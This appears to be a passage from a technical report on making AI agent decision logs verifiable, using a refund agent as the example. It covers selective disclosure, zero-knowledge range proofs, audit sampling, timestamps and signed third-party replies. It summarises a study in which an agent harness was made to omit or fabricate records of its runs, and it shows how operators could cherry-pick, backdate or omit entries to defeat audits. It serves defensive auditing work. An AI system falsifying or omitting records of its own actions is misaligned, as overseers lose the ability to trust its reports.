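Opening several leaves together takes fewer digests than opening them one at a time, because the verifier can compute some of the siblings itself. Opening the regulator's five leaves takes two digests if they are opened together and fifteen if they are opened separately. Farley defines only the proof for a single field, so the retailer and the regulator would have to agree on a format for a combined proof. The regulator should also receive a copy of the log entry without the order number, which the example entry shows in plaintext.

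Which inputs the customer should see is debatable. The fraud score is personal data about the customer, who may have a legal right to see it even if the retailer would rather withhold it. The fraud-score company can check the opened reply against its own records, but everyone else would have better evidence if the company signed its reply.

All three see the same root, so they can tell that their openings come from the same refund. Mih writes that salts make commitments unlinkable across verifiers, but this holds only between different records. Fett and colleagues note that verifiers who compare what they received can recognise the same signed document even if its holder disclosed nothing. Their workaround of issuing many copies with fresh salts suits an identity card better than a log, where several entries for one payment would look like several payments. The link is also useful in a dispute,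 because it lets the regulator and the customer establish that they are discussing the same record.

Agreeing on such selections in advance makes them more credible than choosing them case by case. In *Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts*, a draft about receipts for the handover of authority from one AI agent to another, Sabey (2026) calls a published selection for one audience a profile. The draft's profile for regulators reveals the rules in force and the evidence that somebody approved the handover, but withholds the parties' names and the scope of their authority. A profile adds no cryptography, but a retailer that departs from its published profile has to explain why.

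### Proving a property without showing the value

Suppose the retailer's policy requires human review of every refund with a fraud score of 70 or more. The regulator wants to know whether this refund scored below 70, but the retailer's contract with the fraud-score company forbids disclosing scores. With a salted digest alone, the retailer can only reveal the score or keep it hidden. The retailer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about a hidden value is true and reveals nothing else about the value.

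For a number in a range, the usual starting point is the Pedersen commitment, this time made directly to the score s instead of to a digest:

C = g^s · h^r mod p

Anyone can turn C into a commitment to 69 − s without knowing s:

D = g^69 / C = g^(69−s) · h^(−r) mod p

The retailer then proves that C and D each contain a number from 0 to 255. If the score were 75, D would contain −6, which wraps around in this arithmetic to a number far above 255, so the retailer could not produce the proof for D.

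Each range proof can work bit by bit. The retailer writes s in binary as eight bits b₀ to b₇ and makes a commitment Cᵢ to each bit. It chooses the random values so that the product of all the Cᵢ, each raised to the power 2^i, equals C. It also proves that each Cᵢ contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Eight bits cannot represent a number above 255, so the verifier knows s is in range.

Bulletproofs, a widely used system from 2018, compresses the separate proofs for the bits, so both range proofs together take 17 elements of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. An ordinary computer can make or check them in milliseconds. The technique itself is mature, as the cryptocurrency Monero has used such proofs since 2018 to hide payment amounts.

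The retailer would have to log C as an additional leaf when the agent acted, and even then the range proof would not show that the number in C is the score in leaf 7. Proving that would require a general proof system that can handle SHA-256, and each block of hashed data adds tens of thousands of elementary steps to such a proof. Farley mentions libzk, a Google library for proving statements about existing credentials, such as that a person is over 18. Proofs of that kind take about a second on a phone, which would be acceptable for the occasional disputed refund. Farley requires any such proof to include the receipt's root, since the retailer could otherwise reuse a valid proof about one refund for another. The draft does not define a proof format or a range proof, and Mih's companion contains neither.

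Proofs of more complex statements are less developed. *Authorization Without Disclosure* notes that existing zero-knowledge tools handle single claims in a credential but not an agent's whole authorisation decision, which combines several conditions over one sealed receipt. Proving that the refund agent complied with every clause of its policy would also require someone to turn the policy's prose into exact conditions.

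An operator can get much of the benefit more simply. The retailer's software could log the statement "score below 70: yes" as a separate leaf, next to the score, and open only that leaf. Farley's spending receipts similarly give the share of an agent's budget already used as "low", "medium", "high" or "exceeded" and withhold the ceiling. Such a statement is only the operator's claim, but an auditor who is allowed to see the scores can open both leaves for some of the refunds and check that they agree. For most operators, this currently seems a better choice than zero-knowledge proofs.

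### Redaction receipts

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, takes a different approach, in which the operator removes sensitive values before signing the record and leaves a note of each removal. The draft calls this note a redaction receipt. For a name that the retailer removed from its summary of the input, it could read:

```
{
  "field_path":    "input_summary",
  "original_hash": "<SHA-256 of the original summary>",
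  "policy_id":     "privacy-rule-7",
  "timestamp_ms":  1793714842000
}
```

An authorised person who receives the original summary can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. Everyone else learns which field the operator changed, when, and under which rule. Salted lists and Merkle trees do not provide this information. It would help an auditor because a removal under a standing privacy rule is less suspicious than one without a stated reason.

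The draft has weaknesses as a method of partial disclosure. Its format has no place for a salt, so short values can be guessed from their hashes. The required field `input_hash` covers the agent's whole raw input, so the retailer must reveal all of it or none. Tool calls allow more selective disclosure because the record contains separate digests of each call's input and output. If the agent looked up the order through a tool, the retailer could reveal the order record alone.

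Emirdag also requires every payment record to include at least one redaction receipt, and a transparency service must reject records without one. The service can only count the receipts, so this rule doesn't ensure, as the draft claims, that signed payment records never contain raw personal data. A record would pass if the retailer redacted the order number but left the customer's name in place, while a record with nothing sensitive in it would fail unless the retailer redacted something. It would make more sense to require a receipt with a salted digest for each field the operator redacted, and to allow records with no receipts if nothing was redacted.

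### Cherry-picking

With all these methods, the retailer can mislead by choosing what to show. Suppose it has committed to all eight inputs, including the planted memory note from the earlier example, and the policy allows deductions of 5 to 20 percent. If it opens only the order record and the policy, both match the root and a 20 percent deduction looks routine.

This problem is less serious for identity documents because the issuer and the holder are different parties. A government office that signs a birth date has no interest in what the citizen later hides, whereas the retailer is both issuer and holder. Sabey's draft addresses dishonest issuers with a "complete projection", a copy of the receipt with every commitment opened. The issuer must check this copy before releasing the receipt, and the holder should check it again on arrival. Any smaller selection then comes from a record that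 someone other than the issuer has seen in full. For refunds, no outsider normally receives the complete copy, so an auditor has to receive and check it.

A recipient can also withhold some inputs when passing the document on. Fett and colleagues note that this is possible because the issuer's signature protects each value but not the set of disclosures. If the retailer opens four inputs for the customer, the customer could forward three to a newspaper, and the result would still verify. In SD-JWT, the holder can prevent this by signing a digest of the document and the chosen disclosures, along with the intended recipient and a one-time value. The retailer could sign its own openings the same way, and the newspaper could ask for the signed package. The drafts for agent records do not yet include such a signature. Farley leaves recipient binding to a future revision, and Sabey states that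 anyone who holds a selection can forward it.

Farley adds a rule against misleading fragments. A receipt can list the evidence behind a decision. Each item gives what the issuer checked, the result and the source. The issuer may withhold a whole item but must not show the result "satisfied" while hiding the source, because the reader could not judge how far to trust the result. A retailer should follow the same rule when it divides an input into smaller leaves. Otherwise, it could disclose "deduct 20 percent for opened goods" and withhold the next sentence, "except where the carrier damaged the box".

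Software that checks a selection should also report more than "verified". Sabey's verifier gives each part of the receipt one of three statuses:

- grounded, if the evidence needed to check it is present and every check passed;
- disclosed, if the part is visible but some of that evidence is missing;
- undisclosed.

The inputs selected for disclosure can pass every cryptographic check even if none of them is grounded. In the refund case, the opened policy would count as disclosed but not grounded until the retailer also opened the facts the policy applied to.

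### Letting the auditor choose

The best way to prevent cherry-picking is to let the auditor choose which commitments the retailer opens. An auditor cannot read every refund, but a random sample is enough to find a common fault.

1. The retailer gives the auditor the digest of the latest log entry, which fixes all N refunds in the period.
2. The auditor and the retailer each commit to a random number. They then open both commitments and hash the two numbers together to get a seed.
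3. For i = 1 to 60, they select the refund with the number SHA-256(seed ‖ i) mod N, skipping repeats and continuing until they have 60.
4. The retailer opens all eight inputs of each selected refund by a deadline.
5. The auditor checks the openings against the roots and reads the decisions. A refund that the retailer cannot open counts as a failure unless the log contains a record of a scheduled deletion.

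The retailer must commit to the log before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it could alter the records of only the refunds it would have to show. The shared seed also protects the retailer from an auditor who picks embarrassing cases and calls them random.

If a share p of the refunds cannot be opened, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5 percent and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. Rarer faults need larger samples:

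| Share of refunds that cannot be opened | Sample that finds at least one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample is roughly 3 divided by the share of faulty refunds the auditor wants to be able to detect, and it is almost the same for a log of ten thousand refunds as for one of ten million. The same calculation applies to any fault the auditor would recognise on reading a refund, such as a wrong deduction. If sixty sampled refunds are all clean, the share of faulty ones in the log is probably below 5 percent, but the log may still contain some.

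If the retailer is hiding one bad refund among 5,000, a sample of 60 has only a 1.2 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also ask for every disputed refund, and could take a separate sample of large payments.

Opening every input of a few refunds exposes data about fewer customers than opening one random input from each of many refunds, and it lets the auditor judge each decision as a whole. Suppose each refund has eight inputs, and the retailer cannot open the memory note in 5 percent of refunds but can open everything else. A single random input then has a chance of 5 percent divided by 8 of being a missing note, so the auditor needs 478 openings, exposing data about 478 customers, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Opening all eight inputs of 60 refunds also reaches 95 percent and takes 480 openings, but it exposes data about only about 60 customers.

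The calculation assumes that the log contains every refund. If the retailer never logged one, the auditor cannot select it. The next section deals with unlogged refunds.

### What a verifier may infer from a withheld input

A hidden digest reveals nothing about the content of an input, but the methods differ in what they reveal about its existence.

| Method | What the verifier learns about a withheld input |
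|---|---|
| Salted list with decoys | at most how many hidden inputs there could be |
| Merkle tree | how many leaves there are, and which positions remain closed |
| Redaction receipt | which field the operator removed, when, and under which rule |
| Range proof | that the value has the stated property |

The number of digests can also reveal information. If only returning customers have a memory note, an entry with eight digests instead of seven shows that the customer has been in touch before. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys for such cases, so the retailer would add a random digest to each new customer's entry.

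Decoys cause trouble in an audit because nobody can open one. A retailer that wants to hide a memory note can say that its digest is a decoy, and the auditor cannot refute it. Sabey excludes decoys because a verifier could never establish that it had seen everything. The draft instead fixes a list of seven items for every receipt and commits to each one, even if it is empty. In the refund example, every entry would have the same eight leaves, and a new customer's leaf 8 would contain an empty note with its own salt. Outsiders would learn no more than they would with a decoy, because every entry has eight digests, but the auditor could require the retailer to open leaf 8 to prove that there was no note. A log format for agents should therefore use fixed lists with empty items rather than decoys, at least for inputs.

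A fixed list is harder to use when an agent reads a varying number of documents. The retailer could use one leaf for all retrieved passages, containing a list of their digests and the number of passages. The top-level list then keeps its fixed length, and the auditor learns the number when the retailer opens that leaf.

Mih's companion gives verifiers inconsistent instructions about automatic checks, which an operator can hide one at a time. It tells them to treat each unopened check as a decoy and ignore it, but also to report how many checks remain hidden. The draft allows decoys only in `_sd` lists, and the checks are in a separate list, so an auditor can assume that every hidden check counted is real. If the reported number is three, the retailer has withheld the results of three checks, and one of them may have failed.

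A refusal to open an input is weak evidence against the retailer on its own, since the retailer may have an innocent reason, such as a promise of confidentiality to the fraud-score company. It is sensible to consider who relies on the input. If the retailer argues that its agent followed the policy, it has to open the policy and the order record, and its argument is unproven until it does. If the customer suspects that a memory note swayed the agent, the closed leaf doesn't show whether it did. When the retailer has a good reason to keep the note from the customer, it can open the note for an independent auditor, who checks it against the same root and tells the customer only whether the note affected the deduction.

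## How can an outsider tell that inputs were not omitted or recorded late?

A random sample cannot reveal a refund that the retailer's software never logged. If the software left an input out of the tree, the auditor can open all eight leaves without learning that the model also read a ninth text. The retailer could also write the entry weeks later, once it knows what the customer is complaining about.

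### Two histories, one log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that the retailer cannot rule out omissions by applying more cryptography to its own entries. In the paper's model, the audited party writes and signs its own records, and it may omit actions but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a payment provider, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

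Suppose the retailer claims that a person approved every November refund above 300 euros.

1. In one possible history, the agent paid two such refunds, a person approved both, and the log contains both.
2. In another, the agent also paid a third without approval, and the software left it out of the log.
3. The two logs are identical, and so are their signatures, their hash chains and any checkpoints, which are digests of the log that the retailer has lodged with an outsider.
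4. A rule that reads only these records must return the same verdict for both histories.
5. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

The checkpoint doesn't help because the third refund was never among the entries it covers. The paper generously assumes that the retailer never invents entries. Without that assumption, the auditor would be worse off.

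An auditor can refute the retailer's claim with one authenticated refund that lacks an approval, provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs independent records that would have shown any unapproved refund.

The same argument applies to the inputs of a single refund. The model could have read only eight texts, or it could have read those eight and a note saying "avoid full refunds this week", which the software never hashed. The root is the same in both cases. Fixing the list of leaves in advance doesn't expose the omission if the note is not on the list.

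*Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal, and the Internet-Draft *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) disclaims any assurance that the recorded inputs were true or complete.

### Recorders outside the agent

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that drives a model, calls tools for it and usually writes the record of the run. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs, with omissions in 14 and fabrications in the other 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger outside the harness exposed the false record each time.

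The ledger logged every request to the model, every reply, the processes the agent started, and the files it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions from the record, and entries found only in the record were fabrications or alterations.

Those 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew what was false. For a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions chosen beforehand. That number fell to one only after the researchers saw the records and added exemptions. The method therefore seems reliable once someone has tuned it to a record format.

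Omissions also happen without dishonesty. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left out tool calls the model had made. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record, since a panel of human readers recognised only 37 percent of altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of unaltered ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

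For the refund agent, a similar recorder could sit between the agent software and the model's host and log the whole request, including a ninth text. But Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest and only the harness may misbehave. The customer cannot assume this, because the retailer runs both the agent and the recorder. The researchers also retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. The operator does not control such copies, so they would be better evidence for the customer, if the host keeps them and may release them.

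The recorder's position determines which inputs it can capture. *Mandato* uses a proxy between an agent and its tools, and the tool servers accept connections only from that proxy. In the refund example, the proxy would capture the order record and the fraud score if the agent fetched them through tools, but not the system prompt or the customer's message, which go directly to the model.

| What the retailer might leave out | Who else may have a record of it |
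|---|---|
| A paid refund | the payment provider and the customer |
| A refused refund | the customer |
| The customer's message | the customer |
| The fraud score | the fraud-score company |
| The system prompt, tool definitions, order record, policy or memory note | the model's host |

### Counting attempts and outcomes

A cheaper check compares totals within the log itself. VeritasChain Standards Organization's *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026) promotes such a rule for systems that generate text or images and sometimes refuse. The software logs an attempt when a request arrives and later exactly one outcome for it:

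attempts = generated + refused + errors

The rule can miss a deleted record if the operator also deletes the matching attempt, although the press release says it detects missing or manipulated records within any time window. Suppose a log has 100 attempts, with 90 generated, 8 refused and 2 errors. If the operator deletes one refusal, the outcomes add up to 99 and the check fails. If the operator also deletes the matching attempt, the totals match again (99 = 90 + 7 + 2) and the check passes.

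Kamimura, who wrote the standard, now concedes in revision 04 of the related Internet-Draft, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026), that removing an attempt together with its outcome keeps attempts and outcomes in balance. To detect the removal, an auditor needs a commitment to the whole set of records, such as the log of a transparency service or a sealed batch with a fixed count. Kamimura's *CPP Core* (2026) requires verifiers to compare a tree's size with the sealed number of events. But an event that the software leaves out before sealing is missing from both the tree and the count, so this comparison can't reveal the omission.

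The rule is still useful because the software has to log each attempt before any safety check begins, so the result of the check can't affect whether the request is logged. Each logged attempt must also contain a hash of the prompt, which commits to the input before the decision. The draft doesn't require a salt, so outsiders can guess short prompts. Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone outside the organisation.

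An auditor can make a stronger check by comparing the log with a total that somebody else keeps. If the payment provider's statement for November lists 5,000 refunds, the retailer's log should have 5,000 payment entries, and the auditor can match them one by one. This would expose a hidden payment but not a hidden refusal, because a refusal moves no money. Mih requires a Capsule for every decision, including refusals, but acknowledges that verifiers cannot check this. An operator that refused a request and recorded nothing looks the same as one that received no request. A retailer could reduce the problem by giving each customer a numbered receipt as soon as a request arrives, so that customers hold evidence of requests that the log omits.

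### Sequence numbers and custodians

In Emirdag's draft, which was due to expire on 15 October 2026, an independent custodian runs the transparency service and rejects any record whose number is not exactly one higher than the last. Once the retailer has submitted entry 48213, the retailer cannot remove that entry without the custodian's help. Emirdag states that the guarantees are void if one organisation acts as both operator and custodian, and that a separate operator and custodian could still falsify records by colluding.

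The numbers reveal only omissions that happen after numbering. If the software skips a refund, the next refund gets the number it would have had, and there is no gap. An attacker who controlled the software that captures records could therefore drop a record before it received a number, although Emirdag claims that a gap would give evidence of suppression even under such an attack. The draft also lets the custodian assign the numbers on arrival, in which case a record that the retailer never submits leaves no gap.

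*HANSARD* (2026) uses separate witnesses to observe model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations, and to number what passes through each channel. Their signing keys are in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine. If somebody later removes a model call, this leaves a gap in that channel's numbering. The numbering can't reveal the omission of inputs that reach the agent through a channel without a witness.

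Emirdag also tries to prevent late entries by requiring the operator to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it. But the operator writes the capture time, and the rule doesn't limit how long after the action the capture can happen. A retailer could therefore capture the 3 November refund on 20 November, submit the record immediately and pass the check. The custodian's receipt states when the custodian admitted the record, so an auditor should compare that time with the payment date instead of relying on the 300-second rule.

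### Transparency services

The IETF published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. In this architecture, a transparency service checks an operator's signed statement against a published policy before registering it and issuing a receipt.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as three sibling digests show that the order record is under the refund's root. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared the size of such proofs in a plain hash chain and in their tree. Proving that a randomly chosen event was among 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

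A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday and has six on Tuesday:

```
Monday:   root4 = H1234
Tuesday:  root6 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ H1234 ‖ H56)
```

An auditor who saved `root4` on Monday receives H56 from the service and computes `root6`. If the result matches the root the service signed on Tuesday, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes can require more digests, but the number grows only logarithmically with the log's length.

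A dishonest service could keep two logs and show one to the retailer's auditor and the other to the customer. Each log would pass its own consistency checks. Kamimura suggests that verifiers exchange the roots they have seen, that operators register with several services, or that somebody publishes the roots in a public ledger.

Inclusion proofs also don't show whether the retailer has withheld other entries. If it presents 4,999 refunds with valid receipts, the auditor can't tell whether it registered a 5,000th. The auditor has to ask the service for every statement the retailer registered and compare that list with the retailer's. This would reveal whether the retailer had deleted both an attempt and its refusal, which the counting rule misses, but only if the retailer had registered them.

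A retailer that uses Capsules can register a refund without showing its contents to the service. It signs a separate statement whose payload is the Capsule's 32-byte identifier. A service must not accept the retailer's ordinary signature on the Capsule as a registration.

### A log written afterwards

A hash chain fixes the order of its entries but doesn't prove when they were written. After the customer complained on 10 November, the retailer could have rewritten every entry since 3 November, keeping the original timestamps, then rehashed and signed them all. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in about a minute. Unless an outsider had kept an earlier digest, the new chain would pass verification just as the old one did.

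RFC 3161 defines the standard remedy. The retailer sends a digest to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the digest and the current time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains that this external timestamp shows the digest existed by that time. It does not show when the event took place or which of two events came first.

*Mandato* time-stamps the Merkle root of each batch of entries. Its basic version uses RFC 3161, while the planned version uses qualified timestamps from providers accredited under the EU's eIDAS regulation. EU law presumes that the time and data in a qualified timestamp are correct unless someone proves otherwise. The system is still being built and has no test results. Its author, Racioppi, concedes that an operator can suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals between timestamps or a co-signer.

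The right interval depends on how soon a dispute may arise. With one timestamp at midnight, the retailer would have almost ten hours to change the record of the 14:07 refund. That is acceptable if customers complain a week later, but not if the agent pays 48,000 euros by mistake and staff notice within minutes. Hourly timestamps would reduce the period to 53 minutes.

It matters more that an input commitment existed before the agent acted than that it agrees with other records. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) distinguishes correspondence, where two records agree about what happened, from precedence, where the evidence establishes which came first. If the retailer's log and the provider's statement both show 480 euros, they correspond, but the retailer may have written its entry after the agent acted.

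The draft describes two ways to establish precedence. One is for both sides to obtain outside timestamps. The other is to make the action depend on an unpredictable value that did not exist before the decision. The retailer could adapt the second method to its inputs:

1. The software collects the inputs and computes their root before it asks the model for a decision.
2. It registers the root with a transparency service.
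3. If the model decides to pay, the software includes the root in the payment request.
4. The payment provider stores the root with the payment and refuses any root that it has already seen.

The provider's record then shows that the root existed when the money moved, regardless of the retailer's clock. The root must be valid for only one payment, or the retailer could use one commitment for many refunds. It also needs an expiry time, or a root computed a month earlier would pass. The method works only if the provider cooperates. Where neither method is available, Bradley B requires the record to state that it shows only correspondence.

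### The Capsule draft's labels

Mih gives each Capsule labels that describe the strength of its evidence. A verifier works out the highest value that the evidence supports and reports any label that exceeds it.

| Label | Values | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|
| `attestation_mode` | self-attested; anchored | whether a transparency service has registered the Capsule |
| `ledger_mode` | standalone; chained; anchored | whether the record links to an earlier one, and whether an independent log contains the chain's root |
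| `provenance_mode` | contemporaneous; backfilled | the operator's own statement |
| `time_rung`, for backfilled records | self-attested; witnessed | whether the record cites an independent timestamp for the original event |
| `cross_party_rung` | one side only; acknowledged; fully bilateral | whether the record refers to the counterparty's own signed record |

A backfilled record describes an action that took place before the operator created the record. Suppose an outage destroyed the log entries of 3 November and the retailer rebuilt them from its database on 1 December. The refund's Capsule would then have to include the following block, in which only `time_rung` is optional:

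```
"provenance_mode": {
  "mode":               "backfilled",
  "source_ref":         { <type and digest of the source record> },
  "source_asserted_at": "2026-11-03T14:07:22Z",
  "import_batch":       "recovery-0031",
  "imported_at":        "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
  "time_rung":          "self_attested"
}
```

The retailer must add this Capsule at the current end of the chain, not where the lost entry was. It may register the Capsule and label it anchored, but Mih forbids verifiers from treating that as evidence of when the refund happened. An input commitment in such a record is of little use because the order record reads "sealed" by December, and the retailer would commit to this corrected version unless it had kept a copy of the old one.

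This label is weak because a Capsule without the block counts as contemporaneous. A retailer can hide a late entry by leaving the block out, and a verifier cannot detect this from the Capsule alone. An auditor should compare the time in the Capsule with the date the service registered it. If the two are four weeks apart, the retailer has no outside evidence for the earlier date.

The counterparty label "fully bilateral" also needs caution, because a verifier derives it from the form of the references in the Capsule and does not check the counterparty's signature at that stage. To rely on the label, an auditor has to obtain and verify the signed record from the customer or the payment provider.

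### When an algorithm weakens

Evidence about a refund may have to last for years, while cryptographic algorithms weaken over time. The consequences depend on which property fails.

| What fails | What a forger can do | What remains reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The service's signature algorithm | make false receipts with old dates | digests, and any roots that outsiders saved earlier |
| Collision resistance of the hash function | prepare two inputs with the same digest and commit to both at once | commitments made before collisions were feasible |
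| Second-preimage resistance of the hash function | find a different input that fits an existing digest | only evidence that does not depend on that hash function |

Second-preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find another input that produces an existing digest. It usually lasts longer than collision resistance, so finding a first collision in SHA-256 would not by itself let the retailer replace an old order record.

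Mih's draft includes a format for re-anchoring, which extends the life of an old receipt. A re-anchor statement identifies the original Capsule and its receipt by digest, and records who made the statement and when. A transparency service then registers the statement using its current algorithm. A later verifier starts with the newest receipt, checks that the statement's digest matches the older evidence, and works backwards to the original Capsule. A re-anchor statement can itself be re-anchored, so an operator can repeat the process each time algorithms change.

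The operator has to re-anchor a receipt before the old signature algorithm breaks. Suppose that from 2035 onwards, forgers can break the signature on a receipt dated 2026. If the retailer re-anchored the receipt in 2030, a verifier in 2040 knows that it existed when nobody could forge it. If the retailer waited until 2036, the new statement shows only that the receipt existed in 2036. The retailer could have forged it in 2035 and dated it 2026.

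Re-anchoring a Capsule does not fully protect the commitments inside it. The statement covers the Capsule and its receipt but not the refund's inputs, which the Capsule identifies only by an old SHA-256 digest. If SHA-256 lost second-preimage resistance, the retailer could look for a different order record with the same digest. To prevent this, the retailer would have to rehash the stored inputs and salts with a newer function while SHA-256 was still sound, and register the new digests. It cannot do this for inputs it has already erased, but nobody can open those commitments anyway.

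The signatures in these drafts will need replacing while the evidence may still be needed. Mih's draft specifies Ed25519 for the operator's signature, and Emirdag's specifies ES256. Both depend on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two post-quantum signature standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, which are meant to withstand such computers. In the first public draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), NIST proposed to stop allowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

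Quantum computers threaten these signatures much more than they threaten SHA-256, so an operator preparing for quantum attacks has to renew its signed receipts before its input commitments.

Operators should not wait until 2035 to re-anchor, because they may not learn of a break until after forgers have used it. A retailer should list the algorithms behind each receipt and use a service that signs under a post-quantum standard to re-anchor the records it may need for longest. Mih's format allows the service to use a different algorithm from the original one. The operator's own signature is harder to change, because Mih permits only Ed25519 for it and Emirdag leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision.

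## How can an outsider tell that an input was authentic and reached the model?

Suppose the fraud-score company returned 82 on 3 November, and somebody at the retailer changed the reply to 32 before the software hashed it. The retailer requires human review for scores above 70, but the agent reads 32 and pays without a review. The root, the hash chain and the transparency service's receipt all verify, because the log accurately records the altered reply.

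An auditor who opens leaf 7 sees a score of 32 and a matching digest, which leaves four questions open:

| Open question | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the fraud-score company really send this reply? | the company's signature on the reply |
| Did the model receive the reply? | a receipt from the model's host or from trusted hardware |
| Did the named model make the decision? | a cryptographic proof of the computation |
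| Did the reply influence the decision? | repeated runs with the reply changed |

### Signed replies

The fraud-score company can prevent the forgery by signing its reply. The retailer's software stores the reply and signature together in leaf 7. If the retailer changes 82 to 32, the signature no longer matches the reply, and the retailer cannot make a valid one without the company's key.

Farley's draft has a place for such signatures in the list of evidence behind a decision. An entry for the fraud score could read:

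```
{ "dimension": "x-retailer:fraud_score",
  "state":     "satisfied",
  "source": { "authority": "Example Fraud Scores",
              "ref": "sha256:<digest of the reply>",
              "kid": "<identifier of the company's key>",
              "sig": "<the company's signature>" },
  "as_of":     "2026-11-03T14:07:19Z" }
```

The company signs the canonical form of the dimension, the state, the reference and the time. The digest in `ref` has no salt, so the reply should contain a random value to prevent guessing.

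An auditor may treat the entry as independent evidence only if four conditions hold:

1. The entry contains a signature from the source.
2. The auditor gets the source's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and its identifier matches the one in the entry.
3. The auditor has separate grounds for believing that the receipt's signer does not control that key. At the very least, the two keys must differ.
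4. The signature verifies under that key.

These conditions are strict because the retailer writes every field of the receipt. It could generate a new key pair, label it with the fraud-score company's name, sign the forged reply and put the public key in the receipt. The signature would verify. Farley calls accepting such a key "strictly worse than no signature at all", since it gives false assurance. The draft's test cases also cover two simpler forgeries. In one, the signer copies a trusted company's key identifier into the entry without a valid signature. In the other, it corroborates its own claim by signing it with its own key.

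In the Capsule draft, Mih puts the operator's public key in the signature's own header, so anyone can check the signature without looking up a key. A valid signature therefore shows only that whoever holds that key signed the Capsule's identifier. Mih requires the software to return the key, and the auditor has to decide whether it belongs to the retailer, because otherwise the auditor would accept a Capsule signed by anyone.

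A genuine signature can still be attached to the wrong decision. The signed claim in Farley's format contains nothing from the receipt around it, so the format allows the same claim to appear in many receipts. The retailer could take a real score of 32 for one customer and record it in the receipt for another customer's refund. The company that signs the score can prevent this by including the refund's reference in its signed reply.

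Signatures help least with the warehouse's note, which is the input in dispute. The warehouse belongs to the retailer, so its signature fails the third condition. A carrier that signed a statement about the box when delivering it would be an independent source. A signature establishes who made a statement but doesn't establish that the statement is true. For example, the fraud-score company could sign a score it computed from the wrong person's data.

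### Receipts from the other side

Instead of signing only its reply, a service can sign a record of the whole call. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent calls writes the receipt:

1. The agent presents a signed token that authorises the call and contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service hashes the input it received and the output it returned.
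3. It encrypts both hashes, the time and the result to the owner's key.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt and publishes it in a public log.

The retailer cannot forge such a receipt without the service's signing key. The service also encrypts the hashes, so readers of the public log cannot test guesses against them. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes.

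Figuera designed Sello for owners who do not trust the company that runs their agent. The same retailer owns and operates the refund agent, so the receipts would be encrypted to the party under suspicion. The retailer could instead put an independent auditor's key in the token. The auditor would decrypt the fraud-score company's receipt, hash the reply from leaf 7 and compare that hash with the one in the receipt.

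The protocol fails if the service colludes with the operator, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. The larger obstacle is adoption. Figuera estimates that it is zero in 2026 because services have no reason to issue receipts. A retailer that pays for fraud scores could require receipts in its contract.

When both sides run agents, each can sign its part of the exchange. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, describes four steps. Suppose the customer is a café whose own agent asks for the refund:

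1. The café signs a request that names the retailer and includes a digest of the request, a one-time value, the time and a period of validity.
2. The retailer checks the café's identity and its own rules before it acts.
3. The retailer signs a statement of what it did, with the results of those checks and the digest of the café's request.
4. Each side signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement.

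The café can no longer deny what it asked for, and the retailer cannot claim that the message in leaf 4 was different. Refusals leave the same evidence as payments. Acknowledging a statement does not mean agreeing with it, so the café can sign for the 480 euros and still dispute the deduction. If the café's software cannot sign, the retailer may proceed alone but must mark the record as reduced assurance.

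The Capsule draft's counterparty label, mentioned earlier, summarises such exchanges in three levels:

| Level | What the retailer's Capsule contains |
|---|---|
| `unilateral_fallback` | a digest of the retailer's own signed part |
| `acknowledged_receipt` | also a digest of the café's signed part and a string that links the two |
| `full_bilateral` | also a flag stating that the café's part contains a co-signed result |

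A basic check does not verify the café's signature, so the retailer could enter 64 random hexadecimal characters as the café's digest, set the flag to true, and still reach the highest level. Mih's bilateral draft, still at its first revision, does not define the format of the café's signed part, so auditors cannot yet rely on standard software to check it.

### Comparing a message without showing it

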